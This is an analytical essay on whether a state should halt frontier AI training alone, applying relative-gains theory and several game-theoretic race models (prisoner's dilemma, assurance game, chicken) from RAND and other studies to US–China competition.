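A model's uses are easier to classify as offensive or defensive than its training is. Repairing hospital software is defensive, while planning a first strike on a rival's missile silos is not. Simon's reply to Madariaga fits such cases well, but a state can put a model to a new use much faster than it can turn a fortress into a tank. Rivals would learn more from a halt in training, because a state that hoped to dominate others through AI would have little reason to stop. A halt that rivals could confirm would therefore be some evidence of peaceful aims.

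Whether offence has the advantage is more disputed. An attacker may need to find only one flaw, while the defender has to find them all. If a decisive lead is possible, the first state to achieve it gains something like a first-strike advantage. Dodge and Hochberg add that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. If they are right, a state could not make up for a halt by spending more on ordinary defences.

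A software maker, however, can search its own code before an attacker sees the product. Nuclear forces also make it extremely risky to attack the United States or China, whatever models the attacker has. This kind of deterrence can be cheap. Jervis estimated that deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one per cent of national product in the 1970s, and he argued that the country could offset a rival's spending on trying to disarm it by spending much less.

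Which of Jervis's worlds frontier training most resembles may depend on the danger. For national survival, it looks closest to the world where defence is strong but cannot be told from attack, because rivals cannot tell what a training run is for but deterrence still protects them both. Hacking may be closer to the doubly dangerous world, where attack has the advantage and cannot be told from defence. Halting alone would be more harmful there, because the state that stopped could not easily regain the safety it had lost. If AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, national survival would be in the doubly dangerous world too.

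Governments act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, and those beliefs have been badly wrong before. Leaders in 1914 expected attack to bring quick victories, but trenches and machine guns stopped their armies. Britain and France concluded that defense had the advantage and felt able to react slowly to German rearmament in the 1930s, but in 1940 German tanks broke through in France. Governments could therefore start a needless race by overrating the benefits of an AI lead, or leave themselves exposed by underrating them.

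### Why a state may refuse a deal that helps it

Even if a joint halt would make both states better off, one might refuse because the other would gain more. Scholars call this a concern for *relative gains*. Joseph Grieco used it in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) to defend realism, the school that sees international politics as a struggle for security among states with no authority above them. He was replying to liberal theorists who thought institutions could help self-interested states cooperate, and who assumed that each state looks only at its own gains. A realist adds that a partner may later become an enemy, and could then use its larger gain against the state that gained less.

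A simple formula shows how this can block a deal. Let *V* be what a state gains from the deal, *W* what its rival gains, and *k* how much the state minds a gap between them. The deal is then worth

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

Suppose a joint halt gives A a gain of 5 and B a gain of 8, while no deal gives each of them 0. The deal is worth 5 − 3*k* to A, where *k* is the weight A gives to the gap between the two gains. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth 2 and A accepts. If *k* is 2, it is worth −1, and A turns down a deal that would have left it 5 better off. If B made a trade concession that moved 1.5 from B to A, each would gain 6.5 and A would accept whatever the value of *k*. A's concern about the gap can therefore block a deal only when the gains are unequal and the two sides cannot even them out.

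How much the worry about relative gains impedes cooperation depends partly on the number of rivals. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that it impedes cooperation between two states and can justify treating their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. The effect weakens with more states. If A and B strike a deal in a world of ten rivals, both gain on the other eight, which may matter more to A than falling slightly behind B.

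In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions sidestepped the realist case, and Snidal answered with a further proof. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that the result still rested on two inaccurate assumptions. Even if Snidal's result holds, it offers little reassurance about frontier AI, because the contest is mainly between two states.

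Snidal's other finding, which is more encouraging for a joint halt, is that a concern for relative gains makes much less difference if two states are not in a prisoner's dilemma when they consider only their own gains. Two governments that both feared loss of control enough to prefer a joint halt to racing alone would meet that condition. A disaster that hurt both about equally would also leave *W* close to *V*, so avoiding it would give neither side much of a relative gain.

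The size of *k* can also change. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) attributes states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas earlier writers had attributed it to their preferences. On this reading, a government minds its rival's larger gain when the rival could use it to attack or coerce, and minds much less when it could not. Secure nuclear forces and good cyber defences would then make a joint halt easier to accept and a lone halt safer.

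### Three hard cases

Because New Zealand has no frontier developer, it would suffer no relative loss by declaring a halt. Its rivals could not exploit the halt, and it would be as open to coercion as before. At most, some investors might build their data centres elsewhere. If nothing bad followed, that would be weak evidence of what would happen to the United States if it halted, especially if Jervis is right that others see a small power's retreat as normal. A country that hosts data centres where foreign companies train frontier models, or makes machinery that chip factories need, would have something to give up, and could also slow other countries down.

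In the second case, a state halts frontier training but keeps deploying its existing models. It falls behind in model quality but still earns money from them, and it can use the computing power reserved for training to serve more customers. In the earlier example, wider use kept A slightly ahead of B despite the halt. Customers who want the newest model may still leave, and a rival that speeds up to win them is exploiting the halt in the strict sense.

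Continued deployment makes the halt less reassuring to rivals. Engineers can improve the performance of an existing model by giving it better tools, and a government can install it in its weapons systems. A rival that saw this might decide that the state had merely moved its effort from training to use, and respond as it would to an arms build-up.

In the last case, a rival sees the halt as a trick to keep it behind. Chinese commentators interpreted American talk of a slowdown this way in September 2026. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a country that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He doubted that any American company would slow down itself: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, said that talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse for investments that had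 not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

An American halt alone could not freeze China's position, because China could keep training. The suspicion that a halt is meant to do so makes more sense if the halt is a sham, or if it comes with pressure on China to join or with chip controls like those in Amodei's plan and the data-centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. American officials may see such controls as protection during a slowdown, but a government that wanted to hold China back would also choose them.

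Some Americans suspect the opposite. Dodge and Hochberg claim that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their account, American companies would obey the rules while Chinese ones ignored them, which would be exploitation. Ma's worry, applied to a joint halt, is about relative loss, because China would have to stop while it was catching up.

If both countries kept to the same halt, it could not weaken both of them relative to each other. Each can still expect to be the one that loses, because they disagree about which way the gap was moving before it and about who would cheat. Evidence on the size of the gap could narrow the first disagreement, and inspection might narrow the second.

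If China dismissed an American halt as a trick and trained at its usual pace, the United States would suffer only a relative loss. If China suspected secret American training, it might speed up out of fear. The gap would grow just as it would if China sped up out of opportunism, but the United States would need to respond differently. Letting Chinese inspectors confirm the halt could calm China if it were acting out of fear, but would only assure an opportunistic China that the United States had really stopped training.

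## When stopping first is a losing move

A government that expects its rival to keep training, whether out of fear or opportunism, has to decide whether to race as well. Racing may be the better choice for each government whatever the other does, just as each of two competing petrol stations can earn more by cutting its price whatever the other charges. Or each government may be willing to stop if it could be sure the other would stop too.

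### A model with four numbers

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, built a small model in which either situation can arise. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between "baseline" development and "accelerated" development, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. The payoffs depend on four numbers, and the letters *A* and *B* now stand for payoffs, not countries:

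- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the smaller payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- *x* is the chance that a cautious country gets there first when its rival races. It is below one half. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

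The table gives one country's expected payoffs. Its rival's are the mirror image.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is cautious** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country races** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Racing raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, whatever the rival does. Against a cautious rival the chance goes from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and against a racing rival it goes from *x* to 0.5. Being first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, so the gain from racing is

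*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

Whether a country causes the loss *c* by racing depends on what its rival does. If the rival is cautious, racing brings *c* on both countries, so it is worthwhile only if *g* is greater than *c*. If the rival is already racing, both countries will suffer *c* anyway, and the country gains *g* by joining in.

### Two games from the same table

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3. Then *g* is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The table shows what one country gets when the shared cost is 1 and when it is 2.

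| Outcome for one country | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Both are cautious | 7 | 7 |
| Both race | 6 | 5 |
| It is cautious alone | 4.8 | 3.8 |

When *c* is 1, racing is a country's dominant strategy, because it gets 7.2 rather than 7 against a cautious rival and 6 rather than 4.8 against a racing one. Both countries therefore race and get 6, though each would get 7 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the country that stops first gets only 4.8 while its rival races.

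When *c* is 2, a country no longer gains by racing against a cautious rival, because it would get 6.2 instead of 7. Both being cautious is now an equilibrium, and it is the best outcome for each country. But both racing is also an equilibrium, since a country that turned cautious alone would fall from 5 to 3.8. This is an *assurance game*, often called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

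In both games, stopping alone is a mistake if the rival is certain to race. Abraham and colleagues note that in every version of their model, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. This holds however great the danger is, so in this model fear of AI can justify a joint halt but never a lone one. If *c* were 100, a country facing a racing rival would get −93 by racing and −94.2 by holding back, because holding back would not protect it from the disaster.

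*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, shows that nuclear weapons can produce both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. The decision to build them is a prisoner's dilemma if building costs 1 and lets a state take 2 from an unarmed rival. A lone builder then gains 1 and its victim loses 2, but if both build, both lose 1. Once both have the weapons, the decision whether to fire them is an assurance game. Peace is worth 0, and a state that strikes alone gets −2 because the other side retaliates. If the other side is going to strike anyway, firing first destroys some of its missiles and improves the result from −5 to −4.

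A second RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), found a similar change. It began with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, though cooperation would have given the highest economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons" and the chance of a preemptive strike made the rivalry worse, but adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Both studies show what follows if governments fear a shared disaster enough, but neither measures how large the danger is.

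### How confident a state must be

A government in an assurance game has to guess what its rival will do. The RAND report does not calculate how confident it would need to be, but the answer follows from the report's payoffs. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Racing gains *g* whatever the rival does. Holding back saves *c* only if the rival holds back too, so on average it saves *qc*. A state should therefore hold back only if *qc* is at least *g*, which means

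*q* ≥ *g*/*c*.

With *g* at 1.2 and *c* at 2, the threshold is 0.6. A government that puts the chance of Chinese or American restraint at 50 per cent expects a payoff of 5.4 from caution and 5.6 from racing, so it races. At 70 per cent it expects about 6.0 from caution and 5.8 from racing, so it holds back. If *c* were 1.5, it would need to be 80 per cent confident of restraint, and if *c* were 12, only 10 per cent. When *c* is 1, the threshold is 1.2, which no probability can reach, so the government races whatever it expects its rival to do, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

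Two governments that both want a joint halt can therefore end up racing. If each thinks the other is equally likely to stop or race, both race and get 5 instead of the 7 they would have got from a joint halt. Each will also see the other's racing as proof that it was right to doubt the other would stop.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner, who expects any arms-control agreement on superintelligence to be unstable because of the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on it. In the model, the incentive to break a joint halt exists only if *g* is greater than *c*, but fear can start a race even when neither side would gain by cheating.

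Jervis uses Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together to show how such fear reinforces itself. One hunter may leave his post for a rabbit, although he prefers venison, because he suspects that another hunter will. If he voices this suspicion, the others have more reason to think he will leave, and so more reason to leave themselves. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing that day may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. Likewise, officials who think that losing the AI race would be fatal see a very large *A* − *B* and need a great deal of confidence before they will stop.

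A state can more easily be confident enough to hold back if doing so alone would leave it less badly off. Jervis's example is a proposed guarantee that whites who left Rhodesia would receive fair payment for their property. Most might have been willing to stay if the others did, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave, when property would fetch little. The guarantee would have made people more likely to stay because they would have lost less by leaving late. In RAND's model, a believable promise to share the benefits of AGI would work the same way. If sharing raised *B* from 4 to 7 and left *A* at 10, *g* would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. A shared cost of 1 would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

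### Chicken, and when a lone stop makes sense

In a third game, *chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each driver would most like to keep going while the other swerves, then for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and least of all to crash (Oye, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, 1985). In a 1971 article, Glenn Snyder compared chicken with the prisoner's dilemma as models of international politics. According to *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, one school of deterrence theorists uses chicken as its basic model of two nuclear rivals, because conflict is the worst outcome for both.

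In a game of chicken, a driver who is sure the other will not swerve should swerve. If frontier training were like this, a state facing a rival determined to keep training would do better to stop, although the rival would gain more.

Abraham and colleagues consider a game of chicken unrealistic for AGI. With their payoffs, it requires *c* to be negative, which would mean that racing makes the world safer. Their appendix also suggests that chicken could arise if the second mover gained more than the first, but their payoff table rules this out as long as *c* is positive. The requirement that *c* be negative depends on their assumption that one racing country creates as much danger as two. They list this assumption among the model's limitations, and there is reason to doubt it, since a country with a rival close behind has less time to test its systems.

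Suppose *g* stays at 1.2, but racing costs both countries 1 if one of them races and 3 if both do. A lone racer then gets 7.2, two cautious countries get 7 each, a lone cautious country gets 4.8, and two racers get 4 each. These payoffs make it a game of chicken. More generally, the type of game depends on how *g* compares with the danger from the first racer and with the danger that a second one adds.

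| | Second racer adds less than *g* | Second racer adds more than *g* |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer costs less than *g*** | Prisoner's dilemma: race whatever the rival does | Chicken: do the opposite of the rival |
| **First racer costs more than *g*** | Assurance game: do the same as the rival | Harmony: hold back whatever the rival does |

A government's cell depends on its beliefs about AI. A government that thinks "whoever wins AI wins", as Trump put it, and that the technology is fairly safe sees a large *g* and small costs, which is a prisoner's dilemma. One that fears loss of control more than that, but thinks one reckless developer is enough to cause it, is in an assurance game. A government that thinks the danger comes mainly from the pressure of a close race is in the right-hand column. In chicken it would still be tempted to race against a rival that had stopped, but in harmony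 it would have no such temptation and could stop first without waiting for anyone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a superintelligence race in which harmony is possible. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and allows the harm from catastrophe to far exceed the benefit of winning. In the "Preemption" world, both states race because they fear the rival's first-mover advantage more than disaster. This outcome is most likely when the two are nearly level. In the "Trust" world, an assurance game, both would rather pause together but fear pausing alone. If the catastrophe is bad enough, each state pauses even if its rival races.

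The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But it shows that RAND's result about lone restraint depends on how the modeller counts the danger. RAND's model counts the full danger, *c*, whenever anyone races, even if the cautious country develops AGI first. The result changes if disaster can come only from the first AGI, and only if the country that built it had raced. If the cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of arriving first (*x* = 0.3), a lone racer creates 0.7*c* of danger and a second racer adds 0.3*c*. That added danger exceeds the 1.2 gained by racing once *c* passes 4. A state that puts *c* above 4 should then be cautious even against a racing rival, because it might still arrive first with a safer system.

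### Caution and a halt are different choices

That last argument supports caution but doesn't justify a halt, because a state that stops training until its rival has AGI cannot get there first. RAND's "baseline" countries are still developing AGI, just more carefully, so they are closer to Amodei's pacing than to a moratorium.

Setting *x* to 0 for a state that stops alone adapts the model to a real halt. Its rival is then certain to be first, and *g* rises from 1.2 to 3. A joint halt also postpones the benefits of AGI, so suppose each country loses 1 from the delay. The table keeps the shared danger at 2 and compares the two policies.

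| Outcome for one country | Holding back means caution | Holding back means a halt |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 6.2 | 8 |
| Both hold back | 7 | 6 |
| Both race | 5 | 5 |
| It holds back alone | 3.8 | 2 |

With the same beliefs about the danger, the two countries are in an assurance game over caution but a prisoner's dilemma over a halt, so they might be able to agree to proceed carefully even when neither would keep an agreement to stop. A joint halt is an equilibrium only if *c* is greater than *g* plus the loss from delay, which is 4 here. Even if *c* were 5, each country would stop only if it were 75 per cent confident that the other would too. A short halt would be less risky for a country with a long lead, because it could resume training in time to arrive first.

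Supporters of a moratorium can object that the comparison treats careful development as safe, since RAND doesn't count the risks of the baseline path. If nobody yet knows how to control AGI, a careful country could lose control of it too, and a joint halt would be better than joint caution. Delay could also be a net benefit if researchers used the time well. Amodei's claim that AI's benefits are too great to forgo is an argument against delay. Anyone who expects waiting to do more harm than racing would prefer a joint race to a joint halt. Oye calls this *deadlock*, and points out that states in it have nothing to cooperate about.

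*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models a true halt directly. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone either wins or loses control of its AI, and if both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. The post assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and loss of control −9. The chance of losing control then decides the game:

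| Outcome for one side | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It halts alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control is 5 per cent, and an assurance game when it is 20 per cent. The change comes when that chance equals 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning. The crossover is at 10 per cent if *r* is 9, and at 1 per cent if *r* is 99.

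The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash had argued that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails for AGI because making it and "firing" it are the same act, so a state whose rival secretly built a well-behaved AGI could not retaliate. Ash concluded that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the post's formula, the threshold is 50% only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, and it does not depend on how bad losing the race would be.

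Ash's worry does affect how much trust a state needs. The confidence threshold for RAND's model also works here, with *g* as the chance of keeping control and *c* as the expected harm from losing it. Suppose a state thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. At an 11 per cent chance of losing control, just past the crossover, it would have to be about 90 per cent sure that its rival had stopped. At 20 per cent, it would need to be 44 per cent sure. The post argues that the main AI companies' chief executives take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to be possible in theory, and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 per cent or more. But a government that accepted a risk estimate of 10 or 11 per cent, and weighed the outcomes the same way, would need to be nearly certain that its rival had stopped before it stopped too.

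The size of *r* is also a matter of opinion. A commenter on the post suggested that leaders who hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death might value winning much more than the author assumes, which would raise the crossover.

### Governments that see the danger differently

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same gains and dangers. If one government estimates *c* at 2 and the other at 1, the second will race regardless, and the first, if it knows this, will race too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent a joint halt, and evidence about the danger would help only if it persuaded that government.

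A government may also be unsure what its rival believes. Suppose American officials think there is a 70 per cent chance that China's leaders fear AI enough to want a joint halt, and an 80 per cent chance that leaders who wanted one would trust the United States enough to stop. The chance of Chinese restraint is then 56 per cent, just short of the 60 per cent that the officials need in the earlier example, so they would race even though they think China probably wants to stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but says it is hard for an outsider to know how to interpret this.

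Countries may differ in strength as well as in belief. A leader and a follower have different chances of being first, so one of them may be in an assurance game while the other would race whatever its rival did.

RAND's one-shot model also assumes that somebody will develop AGI. If AGI instead had only a 30 per cent chance of arriving, whatever the countries did, *g* and *c* would both shrink to 30 per cent of their size, so the confidence threshold would not change. The threshold would change if racing brought benefits even without AGI, such as better hacking tools, and RAND's repeated version of the game includes such benefits. Roussel and colleagues found that uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence is possible makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

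### What a race reveals about the racers

States in an assurance game race when they distrust each other, and they would invest as much as states that prefer racing and talk in much the same way. Governments' behavior therefore doesn't show which game they are in. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, takes current investment and competitive rhetoric as signs that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. They may well think so, but distrust would also explain both the investment and the rhetoric.

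Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that scholars apply these games too quickly. When states are in conflict, the first explanation to consider is that they have no shared interest in stopping. With AI, one or both governments may prefer a joint race to a joint halt, in which case reassurance would not help.

Asking the governments would not settle which game they are in either. In the first worked example, a country in a prisoner's dilemma gets 7.2 if its rival holds back and 6 if its rival races, so it has a reason to claim to be willing to stop. A country in the assurance game that has already decided to race has the same reason, since it gets 6.2 if its rival holds back and 5 if its rival races. A government learns more from what its rival does once the rival can confirm that the government has stopped. If the rival still races, it was not in an assurance game,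 or it doubts that the halt will last.

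## Why the leader and the follower face different choices

RAND's model gives both countries the same chance of reaching AGI first, but critics of a moratorium usually assume one country is ahead. The leader would probably win without cutting corners, and cutting them puts that win at risk. For the follower, cutting corners may win a race it would otherwise lose.

### A race between unequals

The superintelligence model by Roussel and colleagues allows for this. Two states each choose to stop or to race, and four quantities describe their situation:

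- The *capability gap*, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead, counting computing power, research progress and the size of its economy. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, is how much a state loses if its rival wins and keeps control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, *C*, falls on both states. If *C* is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
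- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, is how much luck affects who wins.

The winner's *safety level*, *s*, is its chance of keeping control. It is 1 for a state that stopped and 0.85 for a state that raced. Racing therefore carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, but it also adds 0.15 to a state's capability relative to a rival that has stopped. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

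*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is the constant 2.718, and the follower wins with probability 1 − *p*.

What a state should do depends on how *C* compares with two thresholds. Above its *cooperation threshold*, a state stops if its rival stops. Above its *unilateral threshold*, it stops even if its rival races. With *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ, the formulas are:

| | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
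|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | *W*(1 − e^(−*b*))(1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(e^*b* − 1)(1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 |
| **Follower** | *W*(1 − e^(−*b*))*p*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(e^*b* − 1)*p*/(1 − *s*) − 1 |

Each threshold is the rival's chance of winning times a multiplier, minus 1. A state with a weak rival has low thresholds, because it gains little by racing. When *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, the multiplier is 5.18 for cooperation and 19.73 for stopping alone. Roussel and colleagues present their results as charts, so the numbers below are calculated from their formulas. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states do the same thing.

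| Value of *C* above which a state stops | Level with its rival | Leader by 0.2 | Follower by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If its rival stops | 1.59 | −0.38 | 3.56 |
| Even if its rival races | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

The leader's cooperation threshold is negative because racing would expose a likely win to a 15 per cent chance of disaster. If the follower has stopped, the leader has no reason to take that risk, even if disaster would be no worse for the leader than losing.

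### Four worlds

These thresholds produce four "worlds". In *Preemption*, both states race. *Trust* is the assurance game. In *Subversion*, the leader stops and the follower races. In *Safe Harmony*, both stop, and racing is no longer a stable outcome.

| World | Level rivals | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Trust | *C* from 1.59 to 8.86 | never |
| Subversion | never | *C* from 1.35 to 3.56 |
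| Safe Harmony | *C* above 8.86 | *C* above 3.56 |

With these values of *W* and σ, the Trust world disappears once the gap passes about 0.13. Beyond that point, any danger grave enough to make the follower match a halt would also make the leader stop alone. Mutual reassurance is therefore a problem for states that are nearly level. When one state is well ahead, it matters more whether the follower fears disaster enough to give up its small chance of winning.

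At *C* = 2 and a gap of 0.2, it does not. The payoffs are:

| | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Only the leader stops | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Only the follower stops | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The follower races whatever the leader does. If the leader stops, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent, the exploitation that critics of a unilateral halt fear. Yet the leader would do worse if it also raced. Racing would raise its chance of a safe win from 62 to 75 per cent, but it would raise the risk of disaster from about 6 to 15 per cent, and a disaster is twice as bad as a win is good.

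At *C* = 5 both states stop, and the leader can safely go first. The follower would still race if the leader raced, but once the leader stops, the follower gets 0.12 from stopping and only 0.04 from racing. The second premise of the argument against a lone halt, that our stopping will not lead the rival to stop, is therefore false in this case.

The follower's choice also depends on what it would get if it lost. At *C* = 2, it would match the leader's halt if *W* fell below about 0.66, at which point the loser would receive about a third of the value of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, similarly found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries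 in return. The size of the gap partly determines whether that prevents a race.

Luck makes the follower more willing to stop as well. If σ doubles to 0.2, the follower's cooperation threshold falls from 3.56 to 1.57, so at *C* = 2 the follower would match the halt. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, and σ affects only who wins.

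A little experimental evidence suggests that trailing makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought larger immediate rewards, but it built up a risk that reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as appetite for risk, contributed to unsafe choices. However, each player's risk fell on that player alone, whereas an AI disaster would hit both sides.

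### What the result depends on

In this model, a state that stops training alone can still build superintelligence first. The chance is 18 per cent for a state that is level with its rival and 62 per cent for the leader in the example. These figures make sense only if the state resumes in time, since its chance should be zero if the halt lasts until the rival has finished.

With *W* at 1, a state facing a racing rival would then get −0.15*C* if it stopped, and 0.85 times its chance of winning, minus 0.15*C*, if it raced. Racing is better for both the leader and the follower however large *C* is, as RAND found. The two states could still keep a joint halt. At *C* = 5, racing against a rival that had stopped for good would be worth only 0.1, so each would prefer the halt if it valued the status quo at more than a tenth of a win. But the leader's reason to stop alone depends on its lead lasting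 longer than the halt.

In the surveys behind the assumed 15 per cent risk, typical forecasts of extinction were around 5 per cent, while 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters such as permanent loss of control. Those surveys did not separate the risk of racing from the risk of careful development. Changing the assumed risk also has an odd effect:

| Risk from racing | Level state stops if its rival stops | Level state stops even if its rival races |
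|---|---|---|
| 5% | *C* above 2.93 | *C* above 5.16 |
| 15% | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| 30% | *C* above 0.58 | *C* above 21.3 |

Here, a more dangerous race makes stopping alone less attractive, because *s* sets both the danger and the speed gained by accepting it. A riskier race is also a faster one, so a state that stops alone is more likely to lose. If racing became more dangerous without becoming faster, the unilateral threshold would fall. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little confidence. The finding that leaders have lower thresholds than followers is more reliable, because it holds for any level of risk and any positive winner's advantage.

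The model also uses the same *C* for both states. If the leader puts *C* at 5 and the follower puts it at 2, the leader stops and the follower races, which is also what happens when both put it at 2.

### A leader that waits

Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once, though real governments could watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Danger begins when the more advanced firm's models get ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The two economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

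Restraint can be unequal in this model. The leader stops while the follower races to catch up, and from then on both go no faster than safety research allows. The leader gives up its whole lead, but this can still be its best choice if the follower slows down after catching up.

If the follower keeps racing, the leader may end up worse off for having waited. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until the follower draws level and then has to race gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but the lead in this example is also small.

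When the danger is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because a short period without risk is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up. This supports a brief unilateral slowdown but not an indefinite halt. In this model, the best time for a leader to stop is before its models are far beyond what safety research can handle. After that point, it keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

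### What each side knows about the other

A follower can act on its position only if it knows that it is behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race and examines how such knowledge affects the risk of disaster. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

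When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to cut corners and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent if enmity is 1 and 40 per cent if enmity is 0.5, so a short lead can allow little caution between bitter rivals. Amodei's advice that the United States should slow down no more than its lead allows follows the same logic.

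The average danger before anyone knows how large the lead will be can be calculated from the paper's formulas. When the maximum capability is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
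| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. If every American developer halted, fewer teams would remain in the race, which would usually make it safer, but one of those remaining teams would win. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, the danger can be higher or lower than when they know only their own, as the first and third rows show.

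*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended this model by letting luck affect who wins. It calls a race *decisive* if a small lead makes victory very likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is worth the risk only if it is likely to change the result. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important work on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it spent far more on building one.

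When capabilities are public, a follower that is far behind can see that it has little hope of winning, so it has less reason to gamble. But close rivals can also see that a little less caution might decide the race. In the paper's main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above 6, and safer when it is below. Decisiveness is the inverse of Roussel's σ, so the σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 used above correspond to 10 and 5, on either side of that threshold. Whether the United States and China should reveal more about their progress therefore depends on how much luck there is in frontier research, which nobody has measured.

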